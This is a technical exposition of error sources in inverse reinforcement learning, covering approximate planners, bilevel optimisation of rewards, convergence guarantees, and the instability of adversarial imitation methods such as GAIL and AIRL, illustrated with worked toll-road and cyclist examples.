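The junction with eleven equally good routes home shows how the conditional choice probability method, which needs less computation, can go wrong. The analyst knows that the ten right-hand routes are equally good and wants to estimate how much better they are than the left-hand one. Of eleven drivers, one turns left and ten turn right. At the second junction, the ten happen to use only five of the roads, with two drivers on each. The exact method counts all ten roads and gives the second junction a value of $\log 10$, which fully explains the ten-to-one split, so the analyst correctly infers no difference. The conditional choice probability method uses the recorded frequencies, which give a value of only $\log 5$. The analyst then mistakes the remaining $\log 2$, about 0.7, for a preference for the right-hand routes. As more drivers arrive, they use all ten roads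 and the error disappears.

Sanghvi and colleagues measured how much time the shortcuts save. The table gives average training times in seconds for MountainCar, in which a car must climb a hill, and for Objectworld, a grid with coloured objects.

| Environment | Exact method | Nested pseudo-likelihood | Conditional choice probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectworld, 256 states | 32 | 4 | 2 |
| Objectworld, 4,096 states | 10,699 | 341 | 104 |
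| MountainCar, 10,000 states | 4,196 | 589 | 194 |

The accuracy lost by using the two shortcuts depended on the features as well as the amount of data. In the Obstacleworld grid, each state belongs to a path, an obstacle or a goal. A few trajectories are enough to show that the demonstrator avoids obstacles in general, and the exact method did well with that little data. Both shortcuts did poorly, with worse predictions and larger EPIC distances to the true reward, because they also needed good estimates of the policy in individual states. With more trajectories, the difference disappeared. In MountainCar, every state had its own feature, so nothing learned in one state applied to another. All three methods did badly there with little data and about equally well from around 400 trajectories. In Objectworld, where the reward was a neural network, the three methods had similar accuracy at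 every amount of data.

When the behavioural model is right and the true reward is in the class, this kind of planner error is statistical error, because it comes from a poor estimate of the demonstrator's policy and vanishes with unlimited data. When no reward in the class reproduces her policy, more data may not remove the error. The conditional choice probability method assumes that she will keep behaving as she does, while the exact method assumes that she will behave as the fitted model predicts, so the two can converge to different rewards.

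### A shallow planner is a model of a short-sighted person

A planner that looks only a few steps ahead ignores anything that would happen later, which causes an error that more data doesn't remove. Xu, Gao and Hsu (2022), in *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use such a planner for continuous control tasks that are too large to solve globally. At each point in the task, their program plans $K$ steps ahead, compares the result with the next $K$ steps of the demonstrations and adjusts the reward.

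Suppose $K=5$ and a cyclist comes to a fork, with a café two steps to the left and a lake eight steps to the right. The analyst knows that the café is worth 3 and wants to infer the lake's value $x$, which is really 4. If the cyclist plans the whole ride, her log-odds of turning right are $4-3=1$. If she looks only five steps ahead, she doesn't consider the lake, and the log-odds are $-3$.

| Cyclist | How often she turns right | Reward inferred with an exact planner | Reward inferred with a five-step planner |
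|---|---|---|---|
| Plans the whole ride | 73% | $x=4$, which is correct | No value of $x$ fits |
| Looks five steps ahead | 5% | $x=0$, with a perfect fit | Any value of $x$ fits perfectly |

The likelihood depends on the reward only through the policy that the program computes from it. An analyst who believes that cyclists look five steps ahead will therefore infer the same reward from the same data as an analyst who stops at five steps because a sixth would take too much computation. If the cyclist in fact plans the whole ride, both analysts have made the same mistake, although we would attribute one's to the behavioural model and the other's to the planner. The policy divergence that Hong and colleagues use to measure how wrong a human model is would also be the same for both.

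The distinction matters because the analyst who lacked the computing power for a sixth step can fix the problem by getting more, while the other needs to revise her assumption about cyclists. Adding one more reward to the chain, the best in the class under exact planning, separates out the planner's contribution to the error. The gap between the best-fitting reward and this one is due to the limited class, and the gap between this one and the best reward in the class under the actual planner is due to approximate planning. As with the other components, the sizes can depend on the order in which the errors are separated.

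A shallow planner can even help when its error offsets the misspecification error. Suppose the analyst assumes that cyclists plan the whole ride, but both the cyclists and her program look only five steps ahead. If she switches to exact planning, she will wrongly conclude that the lake is worthless.

Short planning can also help when the demonstrator is far-sighted but data are scarce. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a demonstrator who plans optimally with a discount factor $\gamma_0$, and a learner who uses a smaller one, $\hat\gamma$. With $N$ recorded choices, $|S|$ states and rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, they bound the loss in value from following the learned policy by

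$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\hat\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{|S|\,|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|}{2\delta}}+\frac{\gamma_0-\hat\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\hat\gamma)}R_{\max},$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|$ is the number of policies that can be optimal at $\hat\gamma$. The first term is due to limited data and grows with $\hat\gamma$, while the second is due to planning with the wrong discount factor and shrinks to zero as $\hat\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_0$. They call the second term "policy optimization error", but it is a planner error and would remain even if the fitting procedure found the best possible reward.

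The bound is too loose to use for choosing a horizon. For $\gamma_0=0.99$, $\hat\gamma=0.9$ and $R_{\max}=1$, the planner term alone is 90, and no policy can lose more than 100. The explanation also depends on a restriction, because the proof that a short horizon allows fewer policies holds fixed which action has the highest immediate reward in each state. If the reward can be any function of state and action, a learner with $\hat\gamma=0$ can reproduce every deterministic policy by giving a reward of 1 to the action the demonstrator takes and 0 to the rest. Such a reward encodes only her actions, so it can't be used to infer her goal.

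The experiments are better evidence. In four kinds of grid task, the demonstrators used $\gamma_0=0.99$, but the discount factor that best reproduced their actions was below 0.99 at every amount of data. The analyst could find a good value by cross-validation, setting aside 20 per cent of the demonstrations and trying 20 discount factors on the rest. Xu and colleagues counted the states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the demonstrator's, so their results show that a shorter horizon can improve imitation, but not that it brings the reward closer to the true one.

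### Testing the class and the planner

The simplest test of a reward class is to enlarge it and see whether predictions of new behaviour improve. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) compares several reward classes and planners on the same trips. One planner always takes the best route, another is fully soft-optimal, and those in between are soft-optimal for $H$ steps and then follow the best route. The table shows how often the predicted route exactly matched the driver's in nine metropolitan areas.

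| Planner | Weighted sum | Neural network | One number per road link | Network plus link numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best route only | 42.4% | 42.4% | 48.5% | 46.8% |
| Random first step, then best route | 45.2% | 46.2% | 49.0% | 49.9% |
| Soft-optimal for $H$ steps, then best route | 45.5% | 46.3% | 49.3% | 50.3% |
| Fully soft-optimal | 45.2% | 45.4% | 49.2% | 50.1% |

With the fully soft-optimal planner, replacing the weighted sum with the largest reward class adds 4.9 percentage points. With the weighted sum, replacing the best-route planner with the fully soft-optimal one adds 2.8 points, though the two methods also use different loss functions. The effects of reward class and planner are not independent, since the neural network improves on the weighted sum by a point with a random first step but not at all with the best-route planner.

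A larger reward class can also do worse. In the top row, adding the network to the link numbers lowers accuracy from 48.5 to 46.8 per cent. The combined class can represent everything that the link numbers can, so the drop must come from something other than a lack of expressive power. The ranking of classes also depends on the measure. With a random first step, the link numbers match more routes than the weighted sum does, but their average negative log-likelihood is worse, at 26.8 compared with 3.9.

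A larger class may predict better because the smaller one lacked a feature, because the larger one is easier to fit, as a wide neural network can be, or because its extra flexibility compensates for a fault elsewhere. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. The model with a number for each link learned a large positive reward for the gated stretch, which offset the mistaken penalty. This improved the routes, but it doesn't mean that drivers like the gate. If someone corrected the map without refitting the reward, the planner would favour that road too much. Extra flexibility can hide a shallow planner in the same way. If the analyst at the fork gives the road to the lake its own reward, her five-step planner will fit the far-sighted cyclist perfectly with that reward set to 4.

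The reward may still be missing something even if a larger class doesn't predict better. The class with only climbing perfectly fitted the behaviour on the hill with a view, so adding a weight for views would not have improved the fit.

An analyst can test the planner by making it look further ahead and refitting the reward. If the reward and the predictions stop changing, the planner is probably deep enough for that environment. If the predictions get better, the old planner was too shallow. Predictions that get worse are harder to interpret. In the Google Maps data, looking 10 steps ahead before switching to the best route gave the most accurate routes, and training was 70 per cent faster than with the standard fully soft-optimal method. The researchers suggest that people may consider every route nearby and approximate beyond that. But full soft-optimal planning also caused convergence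 problems and sudden jumps in the loss, which a finite horizon provably avoids, so the difference may be due to easier fitting. Overfitting could also explain it, since the largest model has about three parameters for every trip in the worldwide training set. The gain is only 0.2 percentage points, and the researchers used a significance threshold of 0.122, looser than the usual 0.05.

More data would help distinguish these explanations. The advantage of a short horizon should shrink as the number of trips grows if it comes only from limiting overfitting, but persist if drivers are short-sighted. Even then, choosing the horizon by fit leaves the reward less certain. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) considers demonstrators who share a reward but have different, unknown discount factors, and notes that not knowing these factors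 enlarges the set of rewards that fit.

The most direct test of the error from approximate planning is to take a district small enough to plan exactly, fit the same reward class to the same trips with the exact and the approximate planner, and measure the distance between the two rewards. The Google Maps researchers made a related comparison. They simplified the road graph in their test region from 124,402 nodes to 84,944, partly by merging stretches of road that had only one exit. Training became 2.7 times faster, and the share of exactly matched routes barely changed, from 45.4 to 45.5 per cent. The simplification therefore had little effect on predicted routes, although the rewards could still differ.

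Testing a planner on a small district can make it look more accurate than it is. If every destination is within five steps, a five-step planner is exact, and its errors appear only on longer trips. The analyst should therefore repeat the comparison on increasingly large districts and check whether the distance between the rewards grows.

The comparison also doesn't show which planner is closer to the demonstrator's own. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, could tell because they simulated the demonstrators on small grids, with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence. They trained a neural network to imitate how the demonstrators plan and then used it to infer rewards. Learning the biases improved the inferred rewards, but the network's inaccuracy as a planner worsened them by far more. With real people,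 the analyst doesn't know their true reward or how they plan. If the two planners give different rewards for the lake, the exact planner's answer is better only if the cyclists were thinking that far ahead.

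## Optimisation error in fitting a reward

Even with the right behavioural model, a rich reward class and plenty of demonstrations, an analyst still has to find the reward that fits best. She has to run a planner for each candidate reward, and on large problems the planner is itself a search. If the planner stops early, its result can lead her to change the reward in the wrong direction, and running the search over rewards for longer won't necessarily correct the mistake.

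### A search inside a search

Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, write the problem for a soft-optimal demonstrator on two levels:

$$\max_\theta\;\ell(\theta)=\mathbb E_{\pi^E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big],\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r_\theta(s_t,a_t)+\mathcal H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big].$$

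The outer level adjusts the reward parameters $\theta$ to make the demonstrations more likely. The inner level finds the policy that the current reward implies, where $\mathcal H$ is the entropy bonus. If the inner search is exact, the gradient of the outer objective is

$$\nabla\ell(\theta)=\mathbb E_{\pi^E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb E_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

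When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gradient is the difference between the demonstrator's feature totals and the simulated ones. The demonstrations supply the first term, but the second requires trips by a driver who follows $\pi_\theta$, the soft-optimal policy for the current reward. *BC-IRL* (2023) describes how programs approximate the second term with trips simulated from whatever policy the inner search has reached. If that policy isn't $\pi_\theta$, the gradient is biased, and more demonstrations don't reduce the bias because it is entirely in the second term.

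Suppose a busy junction and a quiet one each offer a toll road and a free road, and 20 per cent of drivers pay the toll at each. With a separate weight for each toll, the correct weight is $\log(0.2/0.8)=-1.39$ in both places. For every candidate reward, the inner search starts from even odds. It trains enough at the busy junction to reach the soft-optimal log-odds, but reaches only half the soft-optimal log-odds at the quiet one. At the correct weight, this half-trained policy pays the quiet toll 33 per cent of the time, so the program lowers the weight to −2.77, where the policy pays 20 per cent of the time. The analyst concludes that drivers dislike the quiet toll twice as much as the busy one. With her fitted reward, an exact planner would send only 6 per cent of drivers through the quiet toll.

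An inner search that always restarts and stops at the same point acts like a shallow planner, so its bias counts as approximation error. Many programs instead start each inner search from the previous round's policy. In this example, such a warm start would eventually remove the bias, because the policy catches up once the weight stops changing, and both can stop changing only when the weight is −1.39. If the analyst ends the outer search sooner, the lag still biases the returned weight, and this bias counts as optimisation error.

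There is some evidence that inexact computation harms fits in practice. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that the published maximum entropy algorithms it examines are approximate, and that exact versions learned better rewards in its experiments. Guided cost learning reweights the simulated trips to correct for an unfinished inner search, but this requires accurate weights. *f-IRL* (2020) concludes that two later methods may optimise a different objective from the stated one because their weights are biased.

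The simple gradient also assumes that the program can represent the soft-optimal policy. If a policy network with parameters $\omega$ can't, the analyst needs to know how the best policy *within the network's range* responds to the reward. Write $F(\omega)$ for the outer loss and $G(\omega,\theta)$ for the inner one. The gradient is then

$$\nabla_\theta F(\omega^*(\theta))=-\big[\nabla^2_{\omega\theta}G\big]^{\top}\big[\nabla^2_{\omega}G\big]^{-1}\nabla_\omega F.$$

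The middle factor is the inverse of a matrix with as many rows as the network has parameters, which takes a lot of computation. Sevriukov, Barabanova and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the matrix with one they can estimate from the policy's action probabilities and compress. They report competitive policies on two small control problems. But they prove that the two matrices match only if the inner search is exact and the network can represent the soft-optimal policy. When either condition fails, the replacement is another possible source of bias.

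### What the convergence theorems guarantee

A stationary point is a reward at which the gradient is zero. It may be the best fit, but it may also be only a local peak. The table shows what each theorem guarantees, and none of the theorems bounds the distance to the true reward.

| Method | Reward class | What the theorem reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, single loop (2022) | Nonlinear | Approximate stationary point of the likelihood |
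| Same | Weighted sum of features | Global optimum of the likelihood |
| Zeng and colleagues, offline (2023) | Nonlinear | Approximate stationary point of a surrogate likelihood |
| Same | Weighted sum of features | Near the global optimum of the expected likelihood |
| *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) | Very wide neural network | Global optimum of the sample likelihood, as width grows without limit |

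The single-loop method alternates one step of policy improvement with one small step on the reward, instead of solving the inner problem from scratch. The reward changes slowly enough for the policy to track the optimal policy for the current reward. The method needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-2}$ steps of each kind to reach a stationary point within tolerance $\epsilon$. The analysis assumes that the program can evaluate each policy accurately.

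The guarantee is stronger for a weighted sum of features because of the shape of the likelihood, which equals the demonstrator's expected reward minus the soft value of the starting state:

$$\ell(\theta)=\mathbb E_{\pi^E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb E\big[V_\theta(s_0)\big].$$

The first term is linear in the weights. The soft value is the maximum, over policies, of quantities that are also linear in the weights, so it is convex. Subtracting it from the first term gives a concave function, so any stationary point is a global maximum. This argument does not generally hold for neural networks.

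Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, extend the method to an analyst who has only a fixed set of data and can't run new trips. She first estimates a transition model $\hat P$ from recorded transitions. The inner search then plans in $\hat P$, with a penalty for actions where the model is uncertain. Planning in the wrong model distorts the likelihood, so they optimise a surrogate $\hat\ell$ that differs from the true likelihood by at most

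$$\frac{\gamma C_v}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d^E}\big\lVert P(\cdot\mid s,a)-\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\rVert_1.$$

Here $C_v$ bounds the size of the soft values, and $d^E$ is the distribution of states and actions that the demonstrator visits. The model therefore only needs to be accurate where the demonstrator goes. If she visits $|\Omega|$ state-action pairs and $|S_E|$ states, then, up to a logarithmic factor, on the order of $C_v^2|\Omega||S_E|/((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2)$ transitions spread over all those pairs are enough to bring the likelihood of the best surrogate reward within $\epsilon$ of the maximum. This guarantee covers only the error from sampling finitely many transitions. It uses a likelihood averaged over unlimited demonstrations, so it leaves out the sampling error in the demonstrator's choices, which must be added.

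The computational guarantee says that, after $K$ rounds,

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\mathbb E\big\lVert\nabla\hat\ell(\theta_k)\big\rVert^2=O(K^{-1/2})+O(\epsilon_{\text{app}}),$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ is the largest error in the program's estimates of the soft action values. Going from 100 rounds to 10,000 shrinks the first term tenfold and leaves the second unchanged. The bound is also an average over rounds, so it doesn't guarantee that the last reward is close to stationary. The proof assumes that rewards change smoothly with $\theta$ and that, under any policy, the influence of the starting state fades at a steady rate.

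When the reward is a weighted sum of features, any stationary point of the surrogate is a global optimum. If the demonstrator is soft-optimal for some reward in the class, the fitted policy is then within $\epsilon$ of hers in discounted Kullback-Leibler divergence. This guarantee concerns her behaviour, which is also what experiments on simulated robots tested. On HalfCheetah, a running task where the demonstrator scored 12,175, the learned policy scored 7,641 when the transition model was learned from mediocre data and 11,231 when the data also covered the demonstrator's states well.

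*Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* analyses extremely wide neural networks. Each unit's weights change so little during training that the network's output is nearly linear in the parameters. The objective is then concave except for an error proportional to $1/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of hidden units, so the argument for weighted sums approximately applies. The analysis also assumes that the data are well spread and that the soft planning update steadily shrinks errors within the network class.

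The guaranteed rate is very slow. One version lengthens the inner search by a step each round and needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}$ rounds to bring the average squared gradient down to $\epsilon$. The single-loop version takes one inner step per round but needs $\epsilon^{-8}$ rounds. Both take about $\epsilon^{-8}$ inner steps in total, or 100 million at $\epsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants. The experiments used networks with only 64 units per layer and trained the policy for ten episodes between reward updates, so they provide little evidence about the theorem.

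The same work also claims that the algorithm recovers the true reward. Its corollary assumes that the reward for one action is known, but bounds only a gap in likelihood. It requires $2\ln(2/\delta)/(\epsilon^2m^2(1-\gamma)^2)$ demonstrations for confidence $1-\delta$. For $m=1000$, $\gamma=0.9$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and 95 per cent confidence, that is 0.07 of a demonstration, which can't be enough to recover a person's reward, so the corollary doesn't support the claim. The proof also takes an inequality that applies to rewards chosen before seeing the data and uses it for the reward that fits those data best.

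### Limiting each change to the reward

Even when a method converges in the long run, individual reward updates can make the fit worse. Adversarial methods, which train the reward to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the program's, can be unstable for other reasons, but the simpler alternation can also overshoot. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, propose a way to ensure that no update lowers the likelihood.

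Their theoretical method, Trust Region Reward Optimization (TRRO), starts from a reward $\theta_{\text{old}}$ and its exact soft-optimal policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$. It evaluates a new reward as though the policy would stay the same:

$$\ell_{\text{old}}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{\pi^E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_\theta\Big]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r_\theta-\log\pi_{\text{old}}\big)\Big].$$

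This surrogate has the same value and gradient as $\ell$ at $\theta_{\text{old}}$. Elsewhere it is too optimistic, because a soft-optimal agent would adapt to the new reward and collect more than $\pi_{\text{old}}$ does. Chen and colleagues show that the excess is at most $C\varepsilon(\theta)$, where $\varepsilon(\theta)$ is the largest change in the reward of any state and action. TRRO picks the $\theta_{\text{new}}$ that maximises $\ell_{\text{old}}(\theta)-C\varepsilon(\theta)$, and the fit can't get worse:

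$$\ell(\theta_{\text{new}})\ge\ell_{\text{old}}(\theta_{\text{new}})-C\varepsilon(\theta_{\text{new}})\ge\ell_{\text{old}}(\theta_{\text{old}})=\ell(\theta_{\text{old}}).$$

The second inequality holds because keeping the old reward, with a penalty of zero, is always an option, but it is also always the best one. Changing rewards by at most $\varepsilon$ changes each of the surrogate's two terms by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, so it can raise the surrogate by at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. But $C$ is at least $2|A|/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, so the penalty outweighs any gain. For the pole-balancing task CartPole with $\gamma=0.9$, the gain is at most $20\varepsilon$ and the penalty is about $111{,}374\varepsilon$. Exact TRRO therefore never changes the reward, which is why it never lowers the likelihood. Chen and colleagues mention in a footnote that the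 method can get stuck this way, but don't say it always will.

A penalty on the square of the change would fix this. The surrogate's excess equals the discounted divergence of $\pi_{\text{old}}$ from the new soft-optimal policy. Chen and colleagues prove that no log-probability changes by more than $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, so the excess is at most $2\varepsilon^2/(1-\gamma)^3$. For CartPole this bound is $2000\varepsilon^2$, so a small enough step uphill still gives a net improvement. The steps would be tiny, with no reward changing by more than 0.005 at a time.

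The practical version, Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization (PIRO), replaces $C$ with an adjustable coefficient $\mu$ and measures the change in reward by its Euclidean length on sampled states and actions. In the experiments, PIRO multiplied $\mu$ by 1.5 when an update changed the reward by more than 0.75 and divided it by 1.5 when the change was below 0.33. It also trained the policy only approximately. The guarantee therefore doesn't carry over, but PIRO's final score on CartPole was 313.6, against 19.1 with the theoretical constant.

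The next table gives the true reward that the learned policies collected, averaged over five runs. Each program used one demonstration, except on the pen task, where it used ten.

| Task | Demonstrator | Single-loop method | Best other method | PIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | 5,383 | 3,590 | 5,967 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 5,573 | 1,848 | 5,955 |
| Walker2d | 5,525 | 4,795 | 4,158 | 5,644 |
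| Hopper | 3,633 | 3,316 | 3,536 | 3,362 |
| HalfCheetah | 12,266 | 11,873 | 9,645 | 12,587 |
| Large ant maze | 11.5 | 0.3 | 3.4 | 8.8 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | 1,063 | −251 | 44 | 254 |

With $\mu=0$ and one update of each kind per round, PIRO is the single-loop method, so comparing those two columns gives decent evidence that limiting the reward updates helps. PIRO took slightly longer per round. But good scores show only that the reward works in the environment where the program learned it. Chen and colleagues tested the reward more directly by adding wind to a simulated moon landing. Policies trained on the learned reward mostly coped but sometimes failed. The paper doesn't report the distance between the learned and true rewards.

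### Flat likelihoods

Very different rewards can produce nearly identical policies, for example when they differ mainly on rarely taken actions. The likelihood is then almost flat between them, so an optimiser can stop far from the best reward even though its fit looks excellent.

Suppose a cyclist chooses between a lane and a muddy track. The track is worth −5 to her relative to the lane, so she takes it 0.67 per cent of the time. The analyst has unlimited data and the right behavioural model, which leaves only optimisation error.

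| Inferred reward for the track | Predicted share of rides | Slope of the loss | Loss above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| −5 | 0.67% | 0 | 0 |
| −8 | 0.03% | −0.006 | 0.014 |
| −10 | 0.005% | −0.007 | 0.027 |

If the search starts at −10 and moves by the slope at each step, it needs more than 600 steps to get within 1 of the right answer. An analyst who stops once the slope is smaller than 0.01 would accept −10 immediately, along with any other value below about −4.1. The difference matters if the lane closes and the only alternative to the track is a main road worth −7. The cyclist would then take the track 88 per cent of the time, but a reward of −10 predicts 5 per cent.

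Because the loss rises with the square of the error near the optimum, a loss that is 0.001 above the minimum allows an error of about $\sqrt{0.002/h}$, where $h$ is the curvature of the loss. When the cyclist splits her rides evenly, $h$ is 0.25 and the error is 0.09. For the muddy track, $h$ is 0.0066 and the error is 0.55. With many parameters, the error can be largest in the direction with the least curvature, and the curvature is zero in directions that correspond to potential shaping. To turn a guarantee about likelihood into one about rewards, an analyst must first normalise the reward and then show that the curvature in the remaining directions isn't too small, which the offline and wide-network theorems don't do.

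If the cyclist never took the track in the recorded rides, no finite reward fits best. Gradient ascent from zero with a step size of 1 reaches about −4.6 after 100 steps and −9.2 after 10,000, so the reported dislike of mud depends on how long the program ran.

### Checking the search without the true reward

An analyst can restart the fit from several different rewards, normalise the results and compare them. If the likelihoods differ, at least one search did not reach the maximum. If the likelihoods agree but the rewards don't, the likelihood is flat between them. If both agree, the searches may still have missed the maximum. For example, searches for the muddy track's reward that start at 0, −1 and −2 and stop at a slope of 0.01 all return about −4.1, which is wrong by 0.9. Restarts also share any bias from the inner search, and would return −2.77 for the quiet toll every time.

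A small gradient is a useful sign if the analyst computes it with an accurate policy. For a weighted sum of features, the remaining gap in likelihood is at most the length of the gradient times the distance to the best weights. If the gradient has length 0.01 and the best weights are at most 10 away, the gap is at most 0.1. For a neural network, a zero gradient shows only that the search has reached a stationary point. A gradient computed from an unfinished inner search can also be zero in the wrong place. The computed slope is zero at −2.77 because the half-trained policy pays the quiet toll as often as drivers do. With an exact planner, the slope there would be 0.14.

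To detect this bias, the analyst can freeze the returned reward, keep training the policy and see whether its behaviour changes. At the quiet junction, the share of drivers who pay would fall from 20 per cent to 6. She should then refit the reward with a longer inner search. On a small problem, a better test is to measure how far the estimated action values are from satisfying the soft-optimal equations. If the discrepancy is at most $b$ for every state and action, every log-probability is within $2b/(1-\gamma)$ of its exact value. At $\gamma=0.99$, a discrepancy of 0.001 allows a log-probability error of up to 0.2.

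On a large problem, the experimenter can't check every state, and a policy may have stopped changing only because training never reached a better route. Longer training from the same starting policy may not find that route, so she should restart the inner search from different policies as well. In a simulation, she can also check whether the reward that generated the demonstrations fits them better than the returned one. If it does and the reward class contains it, the search has failed to find the best-fitting reward in the class.

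## Instability in adversarial imitation and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

An analyst who fits a reward by maximum likelihood can track progress by checking whether the likelihood rises. Adversarial methods instead train two networks with opposed objectives, so a gain for one is a loss for the other, and neither network's training curve shows on its own whether the pair is improving.

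### The game

Ho and Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) in 2016. They adapted it from image generators that learn by competing with a detector of fake images. In GAIL the detector is a network called the discriminator. It receives state-action pairs, some from the demonstrations and some from the policy in training, and outputs the probability $D(s,a)$ that a pair came from the demonstrator. The policy earns reward for behaviour that the discriminator attributes to the demonstrator. Write $d^E$ and $d^\pi$ for the discounted share of time that the demonstrator and the policy spend on each pair. The objective is

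$$\min_\pi\max_D\;\mathbb E_{d^E}\big[\log D(s,a)\big]+\mathbb E_{d^\pi}\big[\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)\big].$$

For a fixed policy, the best discriminator is $D=d^E/(d^E+d^\pi)$. Kang substitutes this into the objective and gets a constant plus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence between $d^E$ and $d^\pi$, which is zero only when the two match. A policy that minimises this quantity exactly therefore behaves like the demonstrator.

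Suppose 20 per cent of drivers pay a toll and the rest take a free road, while an untrained policy pays it half the time. The best discriminator gives $D=0.2/0.7=0.29$ for the toll road and $0.8/1.3=0.62$ for the free one. With GAIL's original reward, $-\log(1-D)$, the policy gets 0.34 for paying and 0.96 for taking the free road, so it learns to pay less often.

Fu, Luo and Levine designed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) a year later to recover a reward as well as a policy. They gave the discriminator a particular form:

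$$D=\frac{1}{1+\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{-f}},\qquad f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

Here $g$ is the reward term and $h$ is the shaping term, which enters $f$ as a potential does. The discriminator trains on the same objective as in GAIL. The policy's reward is the log-odds $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which equals $f(s,a,s')-\log\pi(a\mid s)$. The second term averages to the entropy of the policy's action choice, so the policy solves the soft-optimal planning problem with $f$ as its reward. Ideally, $g$ recovers the demonstrator's reward and $h$ absorbs everything that comes from later rewards.

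### Why the game can spiral

A simpler version of the game drops the logarithms. The discriminator assigns a reward $y$ to paying the toll and zero to the free road, and it maximises the demonstrator's average reward minus the policy's. If the demonstrator pays more often than the policy by $x$, that difference is $xy$, and the game is

$$\min_x\max_y\;xy.$$

The solution is $x=0$, $y=0$, where the policy pays as often as the drivers do. Suppose both players take gradient steps of size $\eta$ at the same time:

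$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta\,y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta\,x_t.$$

Squaring and adding gives $x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)(x_t^2+y_t^2)$. With $\eta=0.1$, every step multiplies the distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1.01}$, an increase of about 0.5 per cent. After 1,000 steps the distance has grown about 145-fold.

The players overshoot because each responds to the other's previous position. When the policy pays too rarely, $y$ rises and the policy starts paying more. When its rate of paying reaches 20 per cent, $y$ is still positive, so the policy goes on to pay too often. Since a probability can't go below zero, the spiral here eventually settles into a loop in which the policy swings between never paying and paying about 43 per cent of the time. The reward swings too. After half a turn, which takes about 31 steps, $y$ has the opposite sign, so the analyst's conclusion about whether drivers like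 tolls depends on when she stops.

Smaller steps slow the spiral but do not reverse it. With $\eta=0.01$ and ten times as many steps, the distance still grows by about 65 per cent. If the policy and discriminator update in turn, with each discriminator update using the latest policy, the distance neither grows nor shrinks over the long run. Penalising the discriminator by subtracting $y^2/2$ from the objective does help. The solution is unchanged, and simultaneous steps of 0.1 now reduce the distance by an average of about 4.6 per cent each.

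This toy game is unstable even without neural networks, sampling noise or local optima, all of which are present in real adversarial training. Kang lists the results as failure to converge, convergence to a poor solution, and mode collapse, in which the policy reproduces only part of the demonstrator's behaviour.

### Causes in practice

An under-trained discriminator provides a reward that is close to random. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) started training from a policy that already imitated the demonstrations fairly well. The policy usually got worse at once, because untrained networks were guiding its updates, and in most environments starting from it made very little difference in the end.

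An over-trained discriminator causes the opposite problem. With only a few demonstrations, it can memorise them, and then $D$ is close to zero for everything the policy does. GAIL's reward is nearly flat in this region, with a value of 0.010 at $D=0.01$ and 0.001 at $D=0.001$, so the policy gains almost nothing by moving towards the demonstrator. Log-odds rewards don't saturate there, giving −4.6 and −6.9 for the same two values, but they have no lower limit, so a confident discriminator can produce very large penalties.

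Even a well-trained discriminator gives the policy a reward that keeps changing, because the discriminator's output depends on the policy's current behaviour. The policy's estimates of long-run value therefore always lag behind the latest reward. Reusing old experience to save on simulation makes this worse for AIRL, because its formula contains the current policy's action probabilities while the stored actions came from earlier policies. Orsini and colleagues found that the action-probability term significantly hurt performance, mainly because it worked badly with one method that reuses experience.

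### What a perfect solution reveals

Suppose GAIL reaches its ideal solution. The policy pays the toll 20 per cent of the time, and the discriminator can't do better than guess, so $D=1/2$ for both roads. The policy then gets the same reward on either road, although the drivers' odds of four to one against paying imply that the toll road is worth 1.39 less to them, if nothing later depends on the choice. A new soft-optimal driver trained on this final reward would pay half the time. In the penalised toy game, $y$ also converges to zero whatever the drivers think of tolls.

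Instability and failure to identify the reward are therefore separate problems. When adversarial training cycles instead of converging, it returns a reward far from the one it was meant to find, which is optimisation error. Stabilising GAIL so that it converges removes the optimisation error in the imitation task, but does not make its discriminator an estimate of the reward, because the discriminator only compares the learner's behaviour with the expert's.

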